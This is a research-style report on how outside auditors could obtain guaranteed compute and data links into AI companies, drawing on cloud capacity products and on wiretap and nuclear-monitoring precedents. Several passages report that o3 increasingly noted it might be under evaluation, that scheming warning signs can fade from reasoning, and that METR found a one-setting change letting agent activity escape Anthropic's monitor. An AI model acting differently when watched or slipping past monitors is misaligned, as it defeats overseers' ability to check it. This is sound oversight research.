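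A guaranteed number of tokens per second is ambiguous unless the contract specifies which tokens count. Models read input tokens and write output tokens, and cloud companies treat the two differently. AWS, for example, converts output tokens into quota usage at a rate that depends on the model, according to its *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

The ambiguity is greater for AI agents, which work in many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and adds 10,000 tokens to its transcript at each one, the finished transcript has 200,000 tokens. But if the software sends the whole history back to the model at every step, the model processes about 2.1 million tokens. A supplier who counts every token processed and an auditor who counts the length of the transcript would disagree by a factor of about ten on how much capacity the same run needs.

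If an auditor's capacity is fixed in units of hardware, the auditor could lose speed when the company moves to a larger model. Microsoft, which sells capacity on its Azure cloud in provisioned throughput units, explains that each model version needs a different number of units and gets a different number of tokens from each. For testing a model's behaviour, it would be safer to fix the rate in tokens and make the company responsible for finding enough hardware.

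Retraining a model or analysing its activations doesn't produce tokens at a steady rate, so the natural unit for this work is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator working for one hour. A machine with eight accelerators, reserved for 14 days, provides 2,688 accelerator-hours. The contract would need to name the type of accelerator, because newer ones do much more in an hour.

The delay before the auditor can use a new checkpoint has no real counterpart on a leased line. It matters because a model can change a lot during training. GovAI cites a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the share of cases where the model's output mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Some warning signs may also disappear from the model's written reasoning before the final checkpoint. GovAI, drawing on Apollo Research, says that checkpoints are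 fairly easy to provide, since a company can offer them through the same kind of interface as a released model while training continues.

### Why symmetry translates badly

An office may send as much data as it receives, but a model's input and output usually differ greatly in size. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) gives the example of summarising, which takes in many tokens and produces few. AWS therefore lets customers reserve input and output capacity separately. The agent in the example above used at least nine input tokens for every output token.

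An auditor sends the company test tasks, programs, and examples for retraining the model, and gets back transcripts, scores, logs and perhaps activations. A malicious program could damage the company's systems, and a leaked transcript could reveal how the company trains its models, so each direction needs its own checks. A company might limit what it sends out far more tightly than what it lets in.

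The right to send in something the company did not choose, and have it run unaltered, would be more valuable to an auditor than equal upload and download speeds, which would be of little use. GovAI mentions a modest first step that Apollo Research suggested, in which auditors supply tests and the company runs them on its own checkpoints. This protects the company's models but reveals the tests to the company, which could then train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the auditor's tests.

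### What cloud companies already sell

Companies that build products on AI models also need predictable capacity, and cloud companies sell it to them.

AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes a Reserved tier on Bedrock. The customer chooses how many input and output tokens per minute to reserve, for one month or three, and pays a fixed monthly price. AWS says it does not throttle the number of requests within the reserved amount. Requests above that amount overflow to the ordinary pay-as-you-go service. This resembles a data link with a committed rate and a higher peak rate.

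The Reserved tier "targets" 99.5% uptime, which allows 3 hours and 36 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, compared with about four minutes for a typical leased line.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* lets customers claim service credits when monthly uptime falls below the promised level, but only if they submit the availability for every affected five-minute interval and logs of the failed requests. An auditor on similar terms would therefore need to keep its own records from the first day.

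On Azure, the customer specifies the throughput it needs, and Microsoft allocates the computing capacity and keeps it ready. Microsoft describes the service as stable for "uniform" workloads, but an audit is rarely uniform, since it may combine thousands of short questions with agent runs that last for hours. Microsoft (2024) also introduced a 99% service-level agreement for latency, which covers how fast the model generates tokens.

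The consultancy Redress Compliance reports that Azure's 99.9% availability guarantee applies only when the service does not answer at all. The guarantee does not cover throttling under heavy load or the quality of the model's answers. Azure partly covers slow responses, but only on provisioned deployments. The credit for a breach is 10% or 25% of the monthly charge.

Leaving out quality could matter a great deal to an auditor, because a company can save computing power by serving a compressed version of a model or by giving it less time to reason. The service would stay up and might even get faster, but the auditor would be testing a weaker model than the one the company uses.

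OpenAI has sold similar capacity directly, as Scale Tier. Cloud companies also rent private connections to their data centres, such as AWS Direct Connect and Azure ExpressRoute, which keep traffic off the public internet. These are close to ordinary leased lines. They guarantee the route to the data centre, but a customer must reserve capacity on the model separately.

An auditor could buy both today, but only for models that are on sale. The products do not include unreleased checkpoints or the raw activations of a company's best model. Microsoft offers provisioned capacity for models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples), so a supplier can reserve capacity for a modified model. An auditor might need this to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards.

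### A worked specification

Suppose an auditor wants to run 200 tasks 10 times each and expects the model to process 2 million tokens per run, including the history it rereads at every step. The total is 4 billion tokens. To finish in 14 days, the auditor needs about 3,300 tokens per second, day and night. With half the capacity, the same tests take 28 days. An auditor with five days would need about 9,300 tokens per second.

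All of these inputs are assumptions, and the number of runs is the easiest to dispute. If a model misbehaves on a particular task in one run out of ten, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it. Cutting that chance to about 4% requires 30 runs, which take three times the capacity or three times as long.

The number of runs needed at once depends on the speed of each run. If each run averages 100 tokens per second, including pauses while the agent uses its tools, it lasts about five and a half hours, and the auditor needs 33 runs in parallel to use the full 3,300 tokens per second. Extra capacity would allow more runs at once but wouldn't make any single run faster.

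As in the Hugging Face investigation, the text itself would need only about 0.1 Mbit/s of bandwidth. Logs and activations from a whole data centre would need far more.

A specification could look like this:

| Term | Illustrative commitment | How the auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 3,300 tokens per second at all hours, with at least 33 runs in parallel | Send a known load and count what comes back |
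| Other computing | 2,688 accelerator-hours on a named type of accelerator | Time a standard job |
| Availability | 99.5%, measured over the 14 days | Send a small request every five minutes |
| Model version | Fixed weights, reasoning settings and maximum length of input | Repeat fixed prompts and compare the answers statistically |
| New checkpoints | Available within 24 hours of first internal use | Compare with the company's records |
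| Notice of changes | Five working days, or within 24 hours after an emergency change | Compare with the company's records, and watch for shifts in the repeated prompts |

#### Availability

An availability of 99.5% over 14 days allows about 1 hour and 40 minutes of downtime. If the contract measured availability over a year, the link could be down for nearly two days of the audit and still meet the target. The contract could also extend the audit by the length of any outage, since the company would probably worry more about a delayed release than about a service credit.

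#### New checkpoints

The contract has to specify when the time limit starts. A company may save many checkpoints and use only a few, so a checkpoint's first internal use is probably a better starting point than the moment it is saved.

The full set of tests takes two weeks, which is too slow for frequent checkpoints. A reduced set of 20 tasks with five runs each would need 200 million tokens and take the auditor about 17 hours. The auditor could then run the reduced set on each new checkpoint and run the full set only on those that looked different.

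#### Notice of changes

GovAI suggests that auditors and companies agree in advance on which events should trigger a new assessment. Its examples include a large gain in capability, more computing power or new tools for a model, changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions, and the failure of a safety control. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also treated longer inputs and specialised fine-tuning as reasons to test a system again.

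GovAI notes that many of these events are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the company to report them. A detailed list would at least make it easier to prove that the company failed to report an event.

#### Testing delivery

The auditor could begin with an acceptance test, much as an engineer tests a new circuit. An hour at the full rate would use about 12 million tokens, or 0.3% of the total for the audit. Microsoft similarly advises its customers to set up a small deployment and run their real application on it. It describes a test in which 25 units of GPT-4o capacity reached their limit at 62,500 input and 50,000 output tokens per minute. Those figures apply to one application's mix of input and output, so an auditor should test with its own tasks, and at the company's busiest time of day.

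During the audit, sending a small request every five minutes would give 4,032 readings in 14 days, enough detail to support the kind of claim AWS requires. These requests could run alongside the real work, unlike the overload tests for a leased line.

These tests can measure speed and availability fairly well, but they cannot show when the company first used a checkpoint, or whether it used the reserved accelerators for something else while the auditor was idle. To check those terms, the auditor would need records that the company cannot easily alter.

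#### A rough price

Barking Iguana's blog post *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives prices for reserving Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, on Bedrock. On a one-month term, 1,000 input tokens per minute cost $0.198 an hour and 1,000 output tokens per minute cost $0.99 an hour. If nine tokens in ten are input, the capacity in the worked example would cost about $55 an hour, or roughly $40,000 for the one-month minimum term and $480,000 for a year.

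The smallest reservation in the post, 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens per minute, would finish the same tests in about four weeks for around $21,000. A frontier company's best model would cost more, and these prices exclude unreleased models, staff time and special security. At these prices, reserving capacity for a single audit seems cheap by the industry's standards, but leaving it idle between audits seems expensive.

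### Which claims need capacity?

Apollo Research proposes that embedded auditors organise their work around a company's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo regards its principles, which concern scheming (a model covertly working against its developers), as a minimal starting point. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a company should be able to make with confidence. These claims match the four questions of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, and checking each one would place different demands on an audit link.

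- **What training rewards.** The auditor would need checkpoints from during training, the tasks the model practised on, and the scores it received. Apollo Research would also look at how the company responded to warning signs.
- **What tests find.** This claim depends most on throughput, and the worked specification would suit it.
- **How models behave in internal use.** The auditor would need records of that use, and computing power to search them.
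- **Whether monitors would detect subversive reasoning.** The auditor would need the models' raw chains of thought and a chance to attack the monitors while they run.

A fast connection to a finished model would therefore mainly help an auditor check the claim about tests. To check the other claims, the auditor would need the company to connect the relevant records and live systems to the link.

### Three forms of link

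The auditor's end of the link could be in the auditor's office, on machines in the company's data centre, or at a desk inside the company.

#### A remote endpoint

The simplest form is a network address that auditors connect to from their own offices. It needs little new technology, and many auditors could use it, including ones the company would never invite onto its premises. Distance would hardly slow the work, since 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds about a fifth of a second to a run of 20 steps.

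The main drawback is security. GovAI warns that remote access may expose a model's credentials over the internet, and that the danger is greater when they give access to the model's internals. A private line would reduce the exposure in transit, but not the risk that someone breaks into the auditor's computers.

An auditor also learns little from a remote endpoint about the company around the model. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere the monitor did not cover. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A company could build a copy of its systems for remote auditors, but GovAI points out that the copy would be hard to verify and would soon go out of date.

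#### Reserved machines beside the weights

In this arrangement, the company sets aside accelerators in its own data centre, loads the model onto them, and lets the auditor run programs there. The weights stay in the data centre, and only approved results leave. The auditor can retrain the model or examine its activations without moving very large files.

This form has had less practical use with frontier models. Brundage and colleagues mention trials of PySyft, software from OpenMined, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The trials used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip designed to hide data even from the machine's operator. They aimed to keep the company's model private from the auditor and the auditor's tests private from the company. So far they have involved only small systems outside normal production.

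Without this kind of protection, the company controls the machines and could in principle watch the tests or alter the results.

#### A workstation inside the company

An auditor with a company laptop and permissions like an employee's can read internal documents, question staff and test safety systems in use. GovAI expects this to give the deepest assessments and thinks it could also be safer for the company, which can supervise the auditor and control what leaves the building. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI works this way, although Apollo describes its access as "scoped".

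It also requires the most people. Every auditor needs vetting, a desk and some of the staff's attention, and there are few qualified auditors. Long contact with the staff might make auditors less independent, so GovAI suggests that colleagues who do not work at the company review their findings from time to time.

A workstation guarantees no computing capacity by itself, as OpenAI's open-ended promise to Apollo illustrates.

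| | Remote endpoint | Reserved machines | Workstation inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Repeated tests of behaviour | Retraining and study of the model's internals | Monitoring, security and working practices |
| Main security worry | Stolen credentials | Harmful programs, and leaks through approved results | Sensitive information the auditor sees or overhears |
| Main limit on the audit | Little view of internal systems | The company runs the machines | Few auditors, and pressure on their independence |
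| Capacity | Easy to specify and test | Easy to specify, harder to test for exclusive use | Often left open |

The forms work well together. An embedded auditor could use a reserved endpoint for large tests, and colleagues outside could keep running them after the visit ended. If the two groups got different results from what was supposed to be the same model, they would have good reason to ask the company why.

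### How much assurance could a link provide?

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They estimated in January 2026 when each level might become practical. The last column shows a suggested match between each level and the forms of link.

| Level | Length | Access to models | When practical | Closest form of link |
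|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with some extra information such as chains of thought | Already | Remote endpoint |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least some months | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | Early to mid-2026 | Remote endpoint or reserved machines, plus interviews |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Reserved machines and workstations inside |
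| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full inspection, with records designed to reveal tampering | Possibly late 2027 | All three, plus checks on the hardware |

The estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one the public uses. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness, but it still depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

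AAL-3 requires the auditor to have authority to examine any system or decision. The auditor also checks the company's past use of computing power for large undisclosed training runs. Certificates automatically become invalid when something important changes, so notice of changes is essential to the audit.

AAL-4 should be able to catch deliberate deception, even by a company with ample resources. Its methods include unannounced inspections, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and several independent teams of auditors.

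Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at AAL-1 could cost $300,000 to $600,000, one at AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The $40,000 of reserved capacity in the worked example would be a small part of the cost of even the cheapest audit. Reserving capacity for a year, at about $480,000, would roughly double the cost of an audit at AAL-1 but add proportionally less at AAL-3, where the auditor needs access all year anyway.

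More capacity could make an AAL-1 audit more thorough, but it would not raise an audit from one level to the next. The auditor would still know nothing about a model that the company had not connected to the link.

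## Have other overseers been given guaranteed links, and how did they work out?

Some overseers have had something like an audit link for decades. American police have a legal right to capacity in telephone networks for court-ordered wiretaps. The body that monitors the nuclear test ban runs a private data network to stations around the world, and nuclear inspectors receive data from cameras and detectors inside the plants they check.

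| | US wiretaps | Nuclear test ban | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the link | Police rent lines or use the internet | A contractor working for the test-ban body | Mostly public networks |
| What the overseer is promised | A number of simultaneous intercepts in each area | A connection designed to work 99.5% of the time | Freedom to transmit, but no stated capacity |
| What takes the measurement | The phone company's own equipment | A certified station that signs its data | The inspectors' sealed instruments |
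| Who pays | The government, phone companies and police | Mainly the test-ban body | Each side pays its own costs |

### American wiretaps

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires phone companies to build networks that let police carry out court-ordered surveillance. Older telephone technology had not limited the number of intercepts, but newer equipment was starting to.

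Under the Act, the government had to publish two numbers for each area. The "actual" capacity is the number of simultaneous intercepts a phone company must be able to run immediately. The "maximum" is a ceiling it must be able to reach quickly if police need more. An audit contract would work similarly if it set a low committed rate that the auditor could raise at short notice.

#### How the FBI set the numbers

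The FBI first proposed capacity as a percentage of what each company's equipment could handle. Companies disliked this, and some feared having to dedicate more ports than necessary to the police, according to RCR Wireless' *FBI offers CTIA digital wiretap implementation requirements*. The FBI switched to fixed numbers in its second proposal and kept them in the final version, *Implementation of Section 104 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1998).

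It began with records of intercepts from January 1993 to March 1995. For landlines, it took the number of intercepts on the busiest day at each switch (the computer that connects calls) and added up these peaks for each county. It multiplied the total by 1.259 to get the actual capacity, and multiplied that by 1.303 to get the maximum, rounding up each time. Los Angeles County had a historical total of 1,080, so its requirements were 1,360 and 1,773. Counties with no recorded intercepts were counted as having one, which gave them requirements of two and three. About two thirds of the 3,146 counties got these figures.

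An AI company and an auditor could start from past use in the same way. But auditors have had little time inside AI companies, and their past use partly reflects the limits they worked under.

#### Disputes over what to count

Of the 29 parties that commented on the second proposal, 17 thought the numbers were too high. Thirteen wanted the FBI to divide each area's requirement among the companies there, for example by market share. The FBI refused because market shares kept changing and did not match where past intercepts had taken place. Every company therefore had to be able to meet the whole requirement, so a county with five companies could have five times the capacity the FBI had estimated it would need.

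The longest argument was about the word "simultaneously". The FBI counted all intercepts active on the same day, while phone companies wanted to count only those that captured calls at the same moment. Suppose police are monitoring ten phones, and each is in use for one hour a day at random times. The FBI would count ten simultaneous intercepts, even though three or more of the phones would be in use at once less than 1% of the time.

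The number of lines needed depends on the equipment. Dedicated systems hold a line open for the whole period of surveillance, so ten intercepts occupy ten lines even when nobody is talking. Other systems connect only when there is a call. In its last reply on the subject, *Implementation of Section 104 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), the FBI recounts that one industry group called the dedicated systems "new technology", while the phone company MCI called them "outdated". The FBI could not tell companies which system to use, so it wanted numbers that would work for both.

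Intercepts also vary in how much capacity they need. Most record only which numbers a phone calls or receives calls from, and one channel can carry several of these. But if police are listening to a suspect who uses conference calls, call waiting and voicemail together, they may need five channels. Twenty-five intercepts could require as many as 125 channels. A contract that promised an auditor a number of "tests" would leave the amount of capacity just as unclear.

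In January 2002, a federal appeals court largely upheld the requirements but struck down the FBI's view that five business days was a reasonable time to expand to the maximum. It also asked the FBI to better explain the same-day rule and its decision to set a single number for all types of intercept. The FBI responded in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal. It kept the same-day rule and gave companies a way to work out how many intercepts might involve listening to calls. It dismissed the remaining objections in December 2006, twelve years after Congress passed the Act.

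#### What the police got

By then the requirements had been binding for more than five years, but many landline switches still could not meet them. The FBI estimated that only 10% to 20% of landline switches had the necessary software running, compared with about 90% of newer mobile switches, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), a report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. These estimates were rough because phone companies did not have to report how many of their switches complied.

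The new system was a clear improvement where it worked. Police could often receive data within a day of starting an intercept. Previously they sometimes had to wait several weeks, and officers and company staff had to be at the switch.

The Act specified what phone companies had to provide but not how they had to deliver it. Some companies would deliver only over a T1 leased line, which took up to two months to install and cost about $1,300 up front, then $575 to $1,800 a month. Two companies told one California agency that it needed a separate line to every switch, about 225 in all. Installation would have cost $292,500, and rent would have been at least $129,000 a month. The agency kept using traditional wiretaps, which lacked the new features.

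An audit contract could fail in the same way if it guaranteed tokens per second but let the AI company decide where and how the auditor connected.

Police also complained that phone companies cut off intercepts by upgrading switches in the middle of the night without warning. Some companies offered no support after 5 p.m. Eastern time, which is early afternoon in California. One company said that in about half of the cases it investigated, it referred police to their equipment supplier because the fault lay in how the police operated their own equipment. An auditor would need technical staff too, and a company contact who answers at night.

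Meanwhile, suspects had moved to mobile phones. In 2004, 88% of court-authorised wiretaps were for portable devices, and at four large landline companies no more than about 6% of wiretap orders required the new features. The Inspector General advised the FBI to reconsider spending its remaining money on landlines. A long audit contract could similarly leave an auditor with plenty of capacity on a type of system that no longer poses the main risk. Regular reviews of what the link connects to would help.

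Courts could fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply, but the FBI had never asked for this. Regulators had given many companies extra time, and the law treated older equipment as compliant until the government agreed to pay for changes. An industry representative saw the lack of cases as evidence that companies were meeting their obligations. A police official gave a more practical reason, saying that a hearing would take three months to arrange, while the intercept was needed immediately. A penalty that takes months to enforce would also be of little use to an auditor with two weeks before a release.

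#### Who paid

Congress set aside about $500 million, mainly to adapt equipment installed by the start of 1995. Phone companies had to pay for newer equipment, and the communications regulator declined to create a national surcharge to recover the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. On capacity, the appeals court ruled in *US Telecom Ass'n v. Fed. Bureau of Investigation* (2002) that the FBI had to pay only for systems a company had identified as falling short, not for ones the company might add later.

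The government had spent $459 million by the end of 2007, almost $452 million of it on software licences. The Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) gives no opinion on whether the licences were good value, because the manufacturers would not supply enough information about their costs. An outside funder of audit links could have the same problem, since only the AI company knows what its reserved accelerators cost.

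Police also paid for each intercept, and some agencies could not afford to use all the capacity available to them. The Inspector General found that a traditional wiretap cost about $250 and one with the new features about $2,200. One mobile company's basic charge for a 30-day wiretap was $600 for an agency in Nevada, but $1,775 and $2,600 for two agencies in California. Of 82 agencies that carried out electronic surveillance, 31 said that phone companies' charges limited how many intercepts they conducted.

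#### The 2024 intrusions

In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecoms companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. Press reports in October had said the hackers reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

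This does not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. But those systems are an attractive target, because a list of wiretaps reveals whom the government is investigating. An audit link would also attract thieves, because its records could reveal which weaknesses an auditor had found in a model.

### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not yet entered into force, but a preparatory commission in Vienna, the CTBTO, already operates most of the treaty's monitoring system. The system's stations record vibrations in the ground and oceans, detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and test the air for radioactive material.

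The stations send their data to Vienna over the Global Communications Infrastructure, which is the closest of these cases to a leased line. The complete system has 337 facilities (CTBTO, *Migration of Global Communications Infrastructure complete*), of which 306 had been certified by 2025 (*Disaster Recovery in the CTBTO*, 2025). The network has more than 600 links in over 100 countries, and the CTBTO plans to replace it with a new generation by 2028 (Mfondoum, Linn and Saifulin, *Challenges of building a cost-effective, resilient and secure network in Today's world*).

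Hughes, an American satellite company, says it designed, installed and manages the CTBTO's network, with always-on connections at 264 sites (Hughes 2023). Many stations transmit by satellite to a hub on the ground, and land lines carry the data on to Vienna. An earlier account, *The Global Communication Infrastructure of the International Monitoring System*, describes a mix of satellite links, international leased circuits and private connections over the internet. The contractor ran the help desk, but the CTBTO's own staff also monitored the network's performance.

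The CTBTO designed the network to be available 99.5% of the time and to deliver data within seconds, though actual performance may differ. If every certified facility met the availability target, one or two of the 306 would be out of contact at any moment. The CTBTO can tolerate this fairly well because several stations can often detect the same explosion, whereas an auditor with one link into one company has no such backup.

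The network needed little capacity. The earlier account gives a total of 8 gigabytes a day, which averages about 0.74 Mbit/s, or roughly half of what one T1 line can carry. The hard part was reaching remote places reliably. Because the data is concentrated in Vienna, a disaster at the main computer centre there could seriously disrupt the CTBTO's work.

#### Signed data

The stations also sign their data, because a fast and private line does not prove that the data is genuine. Equipment at the station uses a secret key to compute a code from each batch of data, and the CTBTO checks the code in Vienna with a matching public key. If anyone changes the data on the way, the check fails. But the check cannot detect tampering with a sensor before its readings are signed. Stations therefore have physical protection and tamper alarms, and the CTBTO certifies each station before accepting it into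 the system.

Under the treaty, the organisation, which member states fund, must pay the cost of sending the data and most of the cost of running the main stations. However, the host countries own and operate the stations, and this has caused problems.

Within days of a fatal explosion at a missile test range in northern Russia in August 2019, several Russian stations that test for radioactive material stopped sending data. The CTBTO's head said the station operators had reported communication and network problems, while a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. Some stations later resumed and sent data they had stored. Whatever the cause, the CTBTO could not use its contract with its network supplier to make a host country transmit.

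### Remote monitoring of nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors cannot be at every nuclear plant all the time, so it installs cameras, radiation detectors and electronic seals that run continuously.

The plant's staff can reach this equipment at any time, so the IAEA puts it in sealed housings that show any attempt to open them. Modern instruments also sign their data before it leaves the housing. Inspectors collect the data when they visit, or the instruments send it to the agency by telephone, internet or satellite.

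The IAEA does not need to own these networks. If the data is signed and encrypted, the network's operator cannot read it or change it unnoticed, but can still delay or block it. An ordinary internet connection is therefore good enough for much of this work, if the agency can tolerate interruptions.

Many countries have accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider powers. It requires them to permit and protect the agency's communications, including automatic transmissions from its instruments, but it does not set a minimum speed. The agency and the country normally each pay their own costs, but the agency reimburses extraordinary expenses caused by its requests if it agreed in advance to do so.

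In March 2022, after Russian forces seized the Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia sites in Ukraine, the IAEA stopped receiving data from its monitoring equipment at both. Instruments can store data until a connection returns, so an interruption doesn't always leave a permanent gap in the record.

A government's refusal to cooperate is harder to overcome. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to recordings from some of its cameras. The cameras kept running, but Iran said it would hand over the recordings only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA knew what it was missing but could not make Iran hand over the recordings or put the cameras back.

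### Owning the line and owning the sensor

American police rely on the phone company's equipment to pick out the right calls and deliver them. This usually works because the company is not the suspect and has little reason to fake a customer's conversation. In the nuclear cases, the country being monitored may itself be breaking the rules, so the IAEA seals its own instruments and the CTBTO relies on certified stations that sign their data.

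Like a nuclear inspector, an AI auditor examines the party at the other end of the link. But the auditor usually has equipment like that of the police, and mostly reads what the company's own software reports. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, relied on transcripts that OpenAI had collected, and the first set had gaps.

Signing such records would help only a little. If OpenAI's software had signed the transcripts, the signatures would have shown that nobody altered them afterward, but not that the software had recorded everything or that OpenAI had handed over every transcript.

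An auditor could in principle install sealed instruments in a data centre, for instance to measure its electricity use. But nuclear instruments are used for a simpler task. A camera above a pool of spent fuel only has to show whether anyone has moved the fuel. An auditor may need to know which model a company trained, on what data and for what purpose, and a power meter cannot show any of this. The auditor would also need other methods to check whether the company's data is true.

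The auditor has more control when it tests a model directly, because it chooses the questions and sees the answers. It still has to trust that the company has connected the right model and is not altering the replies. Reserved capacity for these tests produces new evidence, while a faster line for logs and other records mostly delivers more of the company's own account.

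## How much of a training data centre's activity could a link carry?

A 10 Gbit/s line could easily carry everything a model writes during an audit, but not a live copy of all the model's internal calculations. The network inside a large cluster can move about four million times as much data as the line can. An auditor who wants to check a training run therefore has to choose a small part of the data to receive, or do the checking at the data centre.

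The table below gives rough sizes. All the inputs are assumptions. A terabit per second (Tbit/s) is 1,000 Gbit/s, a petabit per second (Pbit/s) is 1,000 Tbit/s, and a terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes.

| Data | Assumptions | Amount | On a 10 Gbit/s line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from 1,000 test runs | 100 tokens a second per run, 4 bytes per token | 3.2 Mbit/s | 0.03% of the line |
| All output probabilities in those runs | 200,000 possible tokens, 2 bytes each | 320 Gbit/s | 32 lines |
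| All layers' activations in those runs | 100 layers, 16,384 numbers per layer for each token, 2 bytes each | 2.6 Tbit/s | 262 lines |
| Log of a company's computing jobs and customer requests | 1 billion entries a day, 1,000 bytes each | 93 Mbit/s | 0.9% of the line |
| Readings of the electric current to each accelerator | 100,000 accelerators, 1,000 readings a second, 2 bytes each | 1.6 Gbit/s | 16% of the line |
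| Capacity of a cluster's internal network | 100,000 accelerators, one 400 Gbit/s port each | 40 Pbit/s | 4 million lines |
| Checkpoint with weights only | 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| Checkpoint for resuming training | 12 more bytes per parameter | 14 TB | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| Text that trained the model | 16.7 trillion tokens, 4 bytes each | 67 TB | 15 hours |

### Tests and checkpoints

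The 1,000 test runs together produce 100,000 tokens a second, and sending their text uses almost none of the line's capacity. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An auditor may also want these probabilities, to see what the model came close to writing. Sending all 200,000 probabilities takes 100,000 times as much capacity as sending the chosen token.

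Most of the probabilities are close to zero, so an auditor could ask for only the 20 most likely tokens. If each token's number and probability together take six bytes, this would need 96 Mbit/s.

Activations come to about 3.3 megabytes per token, even counting only what each layer passes to the next. Sending the activations from a single layer would take 26 Gbit/s. Sending them for only one token in a hundred would take 262 Mbit/s, which is affordable. The auditor could also run a probe beside the model, like the ones Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies, and send only its scores. At two bytes per token, the scores would need half as much capacity as the text.

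Checkpoints are fairly easy to send. An auditor could receive the weights of a trillion-parameter model once a day over a 200 Mbit/s line. But to resume training from a checkpoint, the auditor would also need the optimiser state, which is mainly running averages that help set the size of each change to the weights. Including it makes the file about seven times as large with typical number formats.

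### Inside the cluster

Engineers divide a large model and its training data among thousands of accelerators. The internal network is so fast because the accelerators have to exchange partial results at every step.

A 400 Gbit/s audit link could carry one part in 100,000 of that network's capacity. Even at a tenth of its capacity, the network would carry 10,000 times as much as the link. If the ports ran at 800 Gbit/s, or the cluster had twice as many accelerators, the link's share would fall to one part in 200,000.

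These sizes are plausible for current clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a way to monitor data centres with 100,000 accelerators or more. It takes 100 Gbit/s as typical for one link between a data centre and the outside world. An audit link of that speed would have 1/400,000 of the internal network's capacity.

Much less data enters and leaves the building. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on a trillion-parameter model would use about 67 TB of text, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The final weights are 2 TB. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could train on several times more text with the same number of operations, but even 670 TB would cross a 10 Gbit/s line in about six days.

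The same is true when a cluster serves customers. In one calculation, Cankaya and colleagues assume 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The text alone would come to about 13 Gbit/s. Companies often send each token separately as the model produces it, which adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each and brings the total to roughly 650 Gbit/s. An auditor could receive most of the text over a 10 Gbit/s line, but would then have to read 300 million tokens a second.

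### What could be sent instead

If a fraction *p* of a company's records are false and an auditor checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting a company that misreports 0.1% of its records. This chance hardly depends on the total number of records, so the auditor's workload does not have to grow with the data centre.

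Sampling works poorly when the evidence is rare. If one record in a million shows a dangerous experiment, 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of including one. The auditor also has to recognise a false record when checking it.

Summaries can cover everything, but in less detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to share directly. This would also save the auditor time. However, METR found its own AI analysts often unreliable during the Hugging Face investigation, and an auditor who sees only the summary cannot correct it.

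A company can also send cryptographic hashes, which are short codes, typically 32 bytes, computed from files of any size. Anyone with the file can compute the same code, and it is practically impossible to find a different file that matches. A company that sends the hash of a checkpoint therefore commits itself to that checkpoint without revealing the weights. If the auditor later asks for the checkpoint, the company cannot substitute another without the auditor detecting it.

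To commit to many files at once, the company can build a Merkle tree by hashing each file, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash remains. With 10,000 files, the company can prove that a particular file belongs to the tree by supplying 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes.

A matching hash, like a signature, does not show that the original record was true, so the auditor still has to check its contents.

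### Re-running part of the training

An auditor can check a record of training by repeating part of the training. Training consists of many updates, each of which uses a batch of data to change the weights slightly. An auditor who starts from the same weights and uses the same data should get almost the same result.

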